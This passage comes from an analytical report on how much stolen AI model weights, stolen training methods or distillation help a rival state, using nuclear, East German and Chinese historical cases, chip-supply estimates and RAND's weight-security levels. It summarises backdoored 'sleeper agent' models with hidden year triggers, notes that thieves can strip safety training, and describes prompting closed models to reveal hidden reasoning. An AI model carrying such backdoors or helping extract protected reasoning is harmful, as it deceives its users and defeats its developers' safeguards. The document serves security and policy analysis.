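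The record of first tests also fits the argument poorly. If newcomers lack an essential skill, some of their first bombs should fail, yet MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves note that every country that had tested a bomb by 1995 seems to have succeeded the first time. A later exception is North Korea's first test, in 2006, which was much weaker than planned. An earlier team of newcomers failed inside the United States. Livermore, a second weapons laboratory, opened in 1952 with access to the documents from Los Alamos, but its first two bombs fizzled, and one left its tower standing. Dennis takes these failures as a sign that documents were not enough, but they are poor evidence about copying because Livermore had deliberately avoided the Los Alamos designs and tried a new material, uranium hydride.

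Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, in which Livermore later asked three young physicists with no weapons background to design a credible bomb using only unclassified sources. They succeeded, which shows that a few capable people could work out the physics. But they did not have to cast explosives or machine plutonium, the steps where the British got stuck.

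A follower can make up for some missing skill by buying equipment. Iraq tried this from the mid-1970s, buying vacuum furnaces, high-speed cameras and a press suitable for making explosive lenses. It also obtained computer programs relevant to weapons. By 1991 it had at least five bomb designs, all primitive, but no bomb. The design it favoured was so close to a chain reaction that a fire or a fall might have set it off. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame a shortage of skilled people. But Iraq also lacked fissile material, partly because Israel had bombed its reactor in 1981, so this case, like the others, doesn't isolate the effect of missing skill.

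Skill also seems to matter less once a country has built its first bomb. Three of the four countries that followed the United States to a thermonuclear test took less time than the Americans to get there from their first atomic test, if the layered Soviet bomb of 1953 is counted as thermonuclear. They already had laboratories, trained staff and a supply of plutonium or uranium, and they knew that a thermonuclear bomb could be built.

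The evidence supports Dennis's moderate version of the thesis, that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a programme but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer.

### East German industrial espionage

There have been too few bomb projects to study statistically. East Germany's spying on Western industry left a much larger record, because the foreign intelligence branch of the Stasi, the state security ministry, logged what its informants sent in. The database, which survived the collapse of the state by luck, lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989, with dates, sources and keywords. The median informant sent four items, but one at the East German embassy in Washington sent 5,344.

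Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used this record to estimate what the spying was worth. They measured total factor productivity, the output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain, in 16 industrial sectors of East and West Germany. The working paper of the same name, by Glitz and Meyersson (2017), sets out the method. With *W* and *E* as West and East German productivity in a sector, their main equation is

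change in ln(*W*/*E*) over three years = *ρS* + *ηP* − *θ* ln(*W*/*E*) + sector effect + year effect + error.

*S* is the number of stolen items about that sector in the previous three years, per million euros of East German output. *P* is the difference between West and East in patent applications relative to output, a proxy for ordinary research. The sector effect accounts for lasting differences between industries, and the year effect accounts for anything that affected all industries at once. If spying helped, *ρ* should be negative, because the gap would shrink after a large inflow of stolen items.

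The estimate was −0.049, meaning that each additional item per million euros narrowed the gap by about 5 percentage points over the next three years. The inflow had a standard deviation of 1.4 items per million euros across sectors and years, and an increase of that size narrowed the gap by about 7 percentage points over the same period.

This result could also arise if the Stasi sent its spies into industries that were about to catch up anyway. To test this, Glitz and Meyersson looked for changes in the inflow that the Stasi had not planned. In one test they used only the variation they could predict from informants already active in 1970 and the industries those informants covered then. In another they used informants who stopped reporting, often, they assume, because they had retired, changed jobs or come under suspicion. The estimates became stronger, at −0.066 and −0.121, but the increases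 were not statistically significant. The second estimate is less reliable, because West German counter-intelligence may have been most active in the industries that were advancing fastest. They also checked 18 other developed countries, which received none of the stolen information. They found no significant benefit for any of them, though one might have appeared if the inflow merely tracked something happening in West German industry.

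The published paper concludes that without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) describes the same result as productivity about 15 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and gives the return as roughly 10 billion euros a year.

The total effect is less certain than the three-year effect. In the working paper, West German productivity was 189 percent above East German productivity in 1989, and without espionage the gap would have been only 6.3 percentage points wider. By that estimate, espionage lowered the ratio of West to East German productivity by about 2 percent, compared with 13.3 percent in the later version. The effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in espionage barely changed between versions, from 6.9 points in the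 first to 7.3 in the second, according to ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022). Most of the difference between the totals therefore probably comes from how the economists added up two decades of effects.

East German productivity grew by an average of 4.6 percent every three years in the working paper's data. At that pace, the smaller total equals roughly a year and a half of growth and the larger one roughly nine years. Both totals come from nearly twenty years of continuous spying, and at the end of that period West German industry was still almost three times as productive as East German industry.

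A relatively small number of high-quality items produced most of the gains, which were larger in sectors already close to the West German level. Electronics was far behind but received about two-thirds of the items that the economists could assign to a sector. The working paper estimates that the sector's gap with West Germany was 416 percent in 1989 and would have been 562 percent without them. Delivery could be slow even when a company knew what it wanted. In November 1986, the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered pieces of the technology between May and September 1988.

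Glitz and Meyersson find that the spying also tended to crowd out East Germany's own research and development, which they measure by patents. Patents are an imperfect measure, since a firm working from stolen designs has less to patent even if its engineers are just as busy. But the finding agrees with the historian Kristie Macrakis, who argued from Stasi files that East Germany put more and more resources into stealing technology and that its own innovation suffered. She judged the whole effort a failure. Zatlin, in *Out of Sight*, uses the case of Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of the most capable East German spies, to argue that the Stasi was better at collecting information than at interpreting it, and that it wasted a great deal of time and money. These histories can be right about waste without contradicting the statistics, because a few valuable items could have made up for many useless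 ones.

### China and the stealth fighter

The technology that East Germany's informants stole dated from the 1970s and 1980s. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that weapons have since become so complex that copying hardly helps. It disputes a common view in international relations that latecomers have an "advantage of backwardness", meaning that they can catch up quickly and cheaply by using the leader's research without paying for it.

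*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* compares Imperial Germany's effort to match British battleships before the First World War with China's effort to match American stealth fighters a century later. Germany soon built ships equal to Britain's Dreadnought, a battleship armed mainly with very large guns. China struggled to build an equally good fighter, despite cyber espionage and easy access to the world's published science. The paper argues that greater complexity changed how states produce weapons, and that this made the best weapons harder to copy, outweighing the help that imitators get from global trade and communications. A follower needs an industrial base and experience that stolen files do not supply. *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property*, published in The Diplomat in 2019, infers that the advantage of moving first may be growing.

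The article provoked an exchange in the same journal, published as *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). The two rivalries differ in more than the complexity of the weapons. Imperial Germany was already a leading industrial country when it copied the Dreadnought, while China began its effort much further behind. The remaining gap also does not show that copying saved no time, since China might have been another ten years behind without it. The comparison supports the claim that imitation did not bring China level, but not Gilli and Gilli's stronger claim that imitation no longer saves time or money.

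### What a model file contains and what it leaves out

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of explicit knowledge as knowledge that people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore copy in documents or computer files. A model's weights share features of both explicit and tacit knowledge. The model's skill resembles tacit knowledge because nobody can write down the rules by which it translates a sentence or repairs a program. But the skill is stored in a file, so a thief can copy it perfectly, as with explicit knowledge.

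The tacit knowledge argument therefore mostly fails for anything the model itself can do. The British had to relearn how to cast plutonium because they had only a description of a bomb, whereas stolen weights are the working product. Copies of a file are also identical, while even two bombs built to the same drawings differ a little, and designers have to judge whether the difference matters. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves give a computer program as an example of something much easier to copy than to write.

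The nearest precedent for a copied AI model is laboratory equipment. Dennis describes the polymerase chain reaction, a method of multiplying DNA. At first, each laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Manufacturers later built that skill into a machine. A user now needs only some training on the machine, but a laboratory that owns one does not learn from it how to design the next.

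The weights file also lacks the know-how for training a successor. Engineers at the company that made the model know which data mixtures failed, how to rescue a failing training run, and when a result from a small experiment will hold at a large scale. This knowledge resembles weapons designers' sense of which parts of a simulation to trust. Stealing the training code, and the algorithmic insights in it, would help, but Iraq had computer programs for weapons design and still lacked people who could turn the results into a sound design.

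The file also doesn't include what the developers learned about the model, such as where it is unreliable, which test scores overstate its ability, and what tends to break when it is retrained. A thief can recover much of this by experiment. Weapons designers could run only a few nuclear tests, each of which destroyed the device and most of the instruments near it, whereas a thief can test a model thousands of times and start again from a clean copy after every mistake.

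A stolen model that is good at AI research could supply some of the missing skill. But it could not reveal its maker's unpublished methods unless they were in its training data, and it would contain no information about problems that came up after its training ended.

Missing know-how delays a thief less if the thief has related experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that bomb builders can bring skills from neighbouring fields, such as civilian nuclear power or the study of explosives. A state whose companies already train large models has far more relevant experience than Britain had with plutonium in 1947, so it should lose much less time. The East German result is consistent with this, since the sectors closest to the Western level gained most from stolen information.

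The argument about the Chinese fighter applies poorly to a file of model weights, because much of the difficulty in copying a fighter is in manufacturing, and copying a file involves none. It applies better to the chips that run the model, which a follower must buy or learn to make.

East Germany's experience is more relevant to repeated theft than to the theft of a single model. It gained from information stolen over two decades, during which its own research apparently shrank. A government that expected to steal each new model might likewise let its own training teams decline, and would then be worse off if the thefts stopped. This is a guess based on one planned economy, which had turned to espionage largely because Western export controls kept it from buying the technology.

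## What it takes to use stolen weights

To run a stolen model, a thief needs electricity, software to serve it, and AI chips with enough memory to hold it. One copy fits on a few servers, but a service for a whole country could take hundreds of thousands of chips, which Chinese companies struggle to get.

### From file size to chips

The size of the file depends on how many weights, or parameters, the model has and how many bytes each one takes up. With *N* parameters at *b* bytes each, the file size is

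*N* × *b* bytes.

A model with one trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, a common precision in training. After training, developers can round each parameter to one byte or half a byte, which shrinks the model to one terabyte or half a terabyte, usually with a small loss of quality.

For a model to answer at a useful speed, the chips running it have to hold all of it in their fast memory. If each chip has *m* bytes of this memory, one copy needs at least *Nb*/*m* chips, rounded up. Nvidia's H200, which Chinese companies can buy under an American licence, has 141 gigabytes. The newer B300, which they cannot legally import, has 288. The table includes DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024.

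| Model | Bytes per parameter | File size | H200s for one copy | B300s for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | 1 | 0.67 TB | 5 | 3 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 0.5 | 0.5 TB | 4 | 2 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 1 | 1 TB | 8 | 4 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 2 | 2 TB | 15 | 7 |
| 5 trillion parameters | 1 | 5 TB | 36 | 18 |

These figures are minimums, because a running model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Nvidia's chips usually come in servers of eight. One H200 server can hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, with about a tenth of its memory to spare. Five such servers can hold the largest model in the table.

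### Thousands of copies at work

A single copy of the model in memory can handle many tasks at once, because each time a chip reads the weights it can apply them to many requests together. A thief who wants the model to work on ten thousand tasks at once therefore needs fewer than ten thousand copies in memory.

DeepSeek has published figures that show how many. On one day in late February 2025, its service ran V3 and R1, a reasoning model of the same size, on an average of 1,814 chips. These were H800s, a version of an older Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. They produced 168 billion tokens (fragments of words, about four for every three words) in 24 hours, at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each task. The average number of tasks running at once was therefore about

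168,000,000,000 / (86,400 × 21) ≈ 93,000,

or about 51 per chip. Each task was producing text at over 900 words a minute, much faster than a person can write.

At that rate, 10,000 simultaneous tasks need about 200 chips. A current frontier model would probably need many more. V3 keeps computing low by using only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, and a larger model may use several times as many per token. An AI agent working through a long document or a large program also needs more memory than a short chat. If a frontier model needs ten times as many chips per task, which is an assumption, 10,000 tasks take about 2,000 chips. A thief less skilled than DeepSeek at spreading a model over many servers would need even more.

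Any government with an AI industry could get a few thousand chips, which would be enough for the work a state cares about most, such as weapons research or hacking. Serving the whole economy would take far more. Giving ten million office workers one constantly running agent each would take about 200,000 chips at DeepSeek's output per chip, or 2 million at a tenth of that output.

Running a model costs little compared with training it. RAND estimated in 2024 that inference cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, and cited a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. A thief could have generated more than 15 trillion tokens for that sum.

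### Training the model further

A thief may want to retrain the model, for example to improve its military knowledge or to remove its refusals. Training takes more memory than inference because the computer stores several other numbers alongside each weight. A standard method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model of V3's size would need 10.7 terabytes of memory, which takes ten H200 servers. Methods that adjust only a small set of added weights need much less memory.

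A modest amount of retraining also takes little computing time. DeepSeek reported that pre-training V3 took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens of text. At that rate, fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens would take about 1,800 chip-hours, or less than a day on ten servers. Reinforcement learning takes more computing time because the model has to attempt each task many times, and the thief also needs suitable tasks.

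Training a successor from scratch is a much larger job than fine-tuning. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 chips for almost two months, and this was an unusually economical run. DeepSeek put the cost of the final run at $5.6 million, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an analysts' estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. A follower could therefore fine-tune a stolen model that it could not have trained itself.

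### Where the chips would come from

China makes AI chips, but not nearly enough. In December 2025, the United States decided to allow sales of the H200 to China. IFP (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated in March that the new policy could let in up to a million chips. They would have about four times the computing power of all the chips China could make in 2026, so Chinese output would equal roughly 250,000 H200s. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that actual imports have been much smaller, with only about 40,000 chips entering mainland China by November. If each chip can handle about five tasks at once, those 40,000 could run some 200,000 tasks simultaneously.

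Grunewald also estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely make up almost half of China's AI compute. His main example is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, which reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

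*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the total much higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. The paper notes that China records 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan records sending there. Much of this gap has an innocent explanation, since China records where goods were made, Taiwan records where it first ships them, and the customs category includes ordinary servers. Prices are stronger evidence. The servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. This evidence supports the claim of large-scale smuggling better than the exact total.

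Chinese companies have also obtained chips through foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) describes a gap that opened in May 2025, when the American government stopped enforcing an earlier set of export rules. Subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia may then have bought advanced chips without the required licences.

### The rule on renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it was not allowed to import. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export control agency. BIS said then that export rules did not cover selling computing power over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014.

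A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says its purpose is to stop companies from getting around the limits on chip shipments by using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

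The threshold for significant compute is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them in one data centre, or in several linked ones, would reach the threshold. By the estimates above, 760 chips could run almost 4,000 tasks on a demanding frontier model. The rule therefore hinders training new models or serving a large public much more than it hinders running a stolen model on a small scale.

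A state that had stolen weights would probably run the model on chips at home, because a foreign host country could inspect or seize the machines. The rule on renting does not cover those chips, but it could still affect the state indirectly, since companies that lose their overseas chips will compete for chips in China. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, reports that SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese companies may move training to China and run inference overseas.

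Supply was already tightening before the rule. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported on 9 November that Nvidia was requiring its partners to keep 51 percent of their business non-Chinese, and that the black-market price of a B300 rack had reached $2.8 million. In an interview introduced by Leong (2026), *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*, a journalist who covers the industry says that DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, have the money to buy more compute than they can get.

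A shortage of chips limits how widely a thief can use stolen weights, but it also makes stealing them more attractive, because training a comparable model would take far more chips than running the stolen one.

The November rule also removed an export category for model weights. That category came from a January 2025 regulation that the government had already stopped enforcing. Even if enforced, it would have restricted companies that export weights, not spies who steal them.

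### What the file leaves out

A stolen weights file does not contain the training data. GPT-4's training data was rumoured to exceed 10 terabytes, which is larger than most models' weights. A rival can replace much of the data, because developers collect a lot of their text from public websites or buy it from companies that also sell to others. Data that a developer paid experts to write, or collected from its own users, is harder to replace.

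Stolen weights also come without the developer's code, including the programs that trained the model and the software that lets it use tools, search files and work on a task for hours. Open-source substitutes exist for most of this code, but an agent can perform noticeably worse with software its developers did not build for it.

Reinforcement learning environments are the tasks on which a model practises and the programs that check its work. An environment might be a copy of a software project with a bug to fix and a test that shows whether the fix works. Developers build many of these environments. The weights contain the skill that the model gained from them, but a follower that wants to train the same skill into its next model must build its own environments.

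The file also does not contain the developer's experimental results, including the failures, or the next model, which the developer may already be training when the theft happens.

The weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them as well as the architecture, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. But they show little about the order of training, the choice of data or why the developers chose either.

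### Why methods are harder to steal and to protect

A thief who also wants the training methods has a harder target. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their RAND report on algorithmic insights in July 2026, after a workshop with 20 experts. A developer can keep its weights on a few servers and forbid copies on laptops, but it can't confine a training method this way because too many systems and people hold parts of it.

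The methods for training a frontier model are hard to steal whole because many teams develop them and few people understand the full system. One document or one recruited employee may still supply a useful trick. The Soviet Union had the same difficulty at Los Alamos, where its spy Oscar Seborer saw only his own groups' work.

The methods are also hard to protect, because an important idea can be very short. The workshop participants said that some of the most valuable insights, such as the attention mechanism behind modern language models, could leak in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to reveal an insight. By contrast, a weights file is large enough that defenders have a chance to notice someone moving it.

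The main proposed remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing the research so that each person knows only a part. At the strictest level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, all work takes place at approved sites, and staff may have to accept travel restrictions and live on site. Such rules would slow the leader down, since AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. The experts mostly agreed on the benefits and drawbacks of strict measures but disagreed about whether the benefits were worth it. A company could reasonably protect its weights against states but its methods only against ordinary hackers.

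Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the value of a stolen method with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had stolen the technique before it was published would not have gained a working model, but could have made every model they later trained more useful. A state without large AI companies would gain more from stealing weights than from stealing methods.

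### Can the thief trust the model?

The head of the Soviet secret police suspected that the intelligence on the bomb was a trap, and Soviet physicists checked all of it. A thief can confirm a stolen model's abilities much faster by testing it. It is far harder to find out whether the model also does something harmful in rare circumstances.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built models with hidden triggers for their 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*. One wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. A thief who did not know the trigger could test such a model at length without seeing anything wrong.

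A leading developer could in principle prepare a trap of this kind, but it would be awkward to use. If the developer put the trap in the model it runs for customers, a mistake in the trigger could harm them. If it planted a separate decoy, the thief might notice that the decoy behaves differently from the public version. The thief might also detect the trap by measuring the model's internal activity. Anthropic researchers found that simple measurements of this kind revealed when their sleeper agents were about to misbehave, although they had built these models themselves and a well-hidden trap might be harder to find.

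The model may also behave in ways that neither side wants. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry task force on protecting AI, argued in the conference talk *Security* that developers should treat their own models as a new kind of insider threat. A thief would face the same risk with less knowledge of how the model was trained and where it tends to go wrong. Refusals are a smaller obstacle, because whoever holds the weights can remove the safety training.

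Distrust would probably limit how a government uses a stolen model more than whether it uses one. Staff can review a program or check a chemical calculation before relying on it, and can keep the model off important networks. But a government would have good reason to hesitate before letting the model run military systems or write the code that protects state secrets. It might also hesitate to train a successor with the stolen model, since the new model could pick up some of the old one's faults.

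### Known thefts and leaks

As of early December 2026, no public report appears to confirm that a foreign state has stolen a frontier company's closed weights. This is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. RAND notes that most intrusions by highly capable groups go undiscovered for years, and national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of never became public. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers an official warning from September 2026 about distillation, not stolen weights.

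In early 2023 Meta gave researchers who applied access to the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models. Within about a week someone had posted the files online for anyone to download. The largest model had 65 billion parameters, which take up 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. Within days of the leak, volunteers had compressed the smaller versions enough to run on a laptop. RAND counts this as a clear case of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, and a January 2024 leak from the French company Mistral as arguably another.

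The LLaMA leak shows how quickly people can put weights to use, but it is weak evidence of what a secret theft would do for a rival state. Meta had already shared the files with many outsiders, so nobody had to get past the defences of a company trying to keep them secret. Because everyone received the model at once, no follower gained an advantage over the others.

The case of Linwei Ding is closer to traditional espionage. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade secret theft. Thiergart, apparently referring to the same case, mentions more than 500 documents and calls the chip designs classified, though they were company secrets rather than government ones. Ding took technical knowledge, not a finished model,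 so any recipient would still have had to build the hardware, much as Soviet engineers had to build their own reactors.

### Security levels

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop. For the report, RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways someone might try to steal weights.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of protection |
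|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, commercial security products |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, a log of all sensitive activity |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Very few people with access to the weights, and only through restricted software |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
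| 5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Possibly no connection to outside networks, help from government |

File size matters again at level 4. If the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, stealing a five-terabyte file takes 58 days, which gives the defenders time to notice. The same limit would hardly slow the theft of a short document about methods.

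Companies do not publish where they stand on this scale. In May 2025, Thiergart personally estimated that most frontier companies were completing level 2 and moving to level 3, a few might be starting on parts of level 4, and some were well behind. That estimate is a year and a half old, and companies may have improved since. If it was right, most companies were not yet protected against the routine operations of a leading intelligence service, let alone an operation that a government made a top priority. RAND's experts agreed fairly well about what less capable attackers could do but much less about what states could do, so the likelihood of such an operation succeeding is uncertain.

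Thiergart's task force wanted American companies to have the option of level 5 within three years, by about 2028. One unsolved problem is that companies earn money by letting customers use their models over the internet, and Thiergart said it was still an open question whether a company could run inference at level 5 at all.

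## Experiments on distillation

The effect of distillation is easier to study than that of theft, because researchers can train the same student model with and without a teacher.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted small, cheap models that behaved like large ones. A network that sorts images gives every possible label a score, *z*, and turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of label *i* is

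*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

where the sum runs over all the labels and *T* is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a photograph of a BMW scores 5 for BMW, 2 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At temperature 1, the probabilities are about 95, 5 and 0.6 percent. At temperature 5, they are 52, 29 and 19 percent.

An ordinary training label contains only the correct answer. The teacher's probabilities also show which wrong answers are nearly right, so the student can learn how the teacher generalises. Raising the temperature makes the small probabilities large enough to affect training. The student then learns by minimising

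*L* = (1 − *w*) × *T*² × *H*(*p*, *q*) + *w* × *H*(*y*, *q*′).

*p* and *q* are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at the high temperature, *q*′ is the student's at temperature 1, and *y* is the correct label. *H* is the cross-entropy, *H*(*p*, *q*) = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ, which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The first term therefore pulls the student towards the teacher, and the second pulls it towards the correct answer. A high temperature weakens the first term's pull, and the factor *T*² offsets this. Hinton and his colleagues usually got the best results with a small *w*.

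"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports tests of distillation on images of handwritten digits. A large network, the teacher, made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network, the student, made 146 when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when trained by distillation. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's strong bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

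A language model makes the same kind of choice at every step, and the possible labels are all the tokens in its vocabulary. A company that distils its own model can train the new model to match the probability the original gives to each token.

### What an API leaves out

An outside customer usually receives only the text. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) that this rules out distillation in its original sense. The customer can still fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers. For an answer made up of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the student minimises

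*L* = −Σₜ ln *q*(*y*ₜ | prompt, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

which is lowest when the student gives a high probability to each token that the teacher chose.

Averaged over many samples, this equals the cross-entropy of the original method at temperature 1. Sampled text therefore trains the student towards the same target, but each token carries much less information. If the teacher gives a token a probability of one in a million, anyone who can see the probabilities learns this from a single query, while a customer who sees only text would have to repeat the prompt about a million times before the token appeared once. In practice the student trains on most contexts only once and learns the pattern from many similar ones, so hiding the probabilities makes distillation less efficient but does not prevent it.

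Hiding the chain of thought probably hinders the student more. The average mathematics example in the data DeepSeek used to distil its R1 model was about 6,100 tokens long, mostly reasoning. A customer who received only the final answer would often get a single number. Lambert argues in a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that data without the reasoning would be very hard to train on, so anyone distilling a closed model has to extract the reasoning from the API against the owner's wishes. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that cleverly written prompts can still get American models to reveal it. A follower could also ask for a fully explained solution in the visible answer, or have its own model write the reasoning and check the result against the leader's answer.

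### Scoring the student's own attempts

Training on the teacher's text has another weakness. During training, the student continues only text the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including mistakes the teacher would never have made. *Latent-MOPD* (2026) explains that on-policy distillation reduces this mismatch by having the student write the answer and the teacher score every token.

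One version of the score appears in *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model. For each token *u* that the student wrote, the score is

*A* = ln *p*(*u*) − ln *q*(*u*),

where *p*(*u*) is the probability that the teacher would have given the token at that point and *q*(*u*) is the student's own. If the teacher gives it 50 percent and the student 10 percent, *A* is about 1.6, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 10 percent and the student 40, *A* is about −1.4, and training makes it less likely.

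On average, this procedure minimises the reverse KL divergence, Σ *q* ln(*q*/*p*), which is zero when the two models agree. It mainly penalises the student for writing what the teacher would not, and much less for leaving out some of what the teacher might write. That suits a student too small to imitate its teacher completely.

Distillation can work with little information from the teacher about each token. In *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026), the teacher returns probabilities only for its most likely tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) merged seven specialist models into one student using a single number per token, the teacher's probability for the token that the student had written. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reduces the score to +1 if the teacher rates the token higher than the student does and −1 if it rates it lower, with results that were as good or better.

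But even a plus or a minus requires the teacher's probability for text the teacher did not write, and an API that returns only text does not supply it. On-policy distillation is therefore mainly available to those who hold the teacher's weights. A developer can use it with open-weight models or its own specialist models. A thief could use it with stolen weights to train a different model that ran better on the chips at hand, and would get more out of each example than an API customer. The teacher and the student usually need to divide text into the same tokens, although *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) cites recent methods that work without this.

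### From style to ability

Early attempts to imitate ChatGPT looked more successful than they were. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. The models picked up ChatGPT's style far more than its accuracy. Human raters thought their answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but automatic tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the training data did not cover well.

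That result is now mostly out of date. DeepSeek's distillation data contained about 4.3 billion tokens, almost 30 times as many as the imitators of 2023 used, and its student models started from stronger base models. The earlier imitators also trained on short answers, while a reasoning model's output shows how it reached the answer, including the attempts it abandoned.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tests what distillation adds by comparing versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on the share of problems each solves at least once in up to 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning did not take the model beyond what its base version could reach with enough attempts. The version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 exceeded that limit, apparently because it had learned new ways of reasoning from the teacher. The study used a small model and an early form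 of reinforcement learning, so the limit may not apply to today's much longer training runs.

The old finding still holds for knowledge. A student model trained on thousands of solutions to mathematics problems does not acquire its teacher's knowledge of chemistry. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual recall.

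### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The best-known experiment is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the Chinese company DeepSeek's first major reasoning model. DeepSeek had a partly trained version of R1 attempt a large set of problems several times each and kept only the correct solutions, about 600,000. It added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, then fine-tuned six open-weight models on the combined set, making two or three passes through it. The six models got no reinforcement learning.

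The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four benchmarks: AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students), MATH-500 (a broader set of mathematics problems), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). The student models shown are from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
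|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher (671 billion parameters) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
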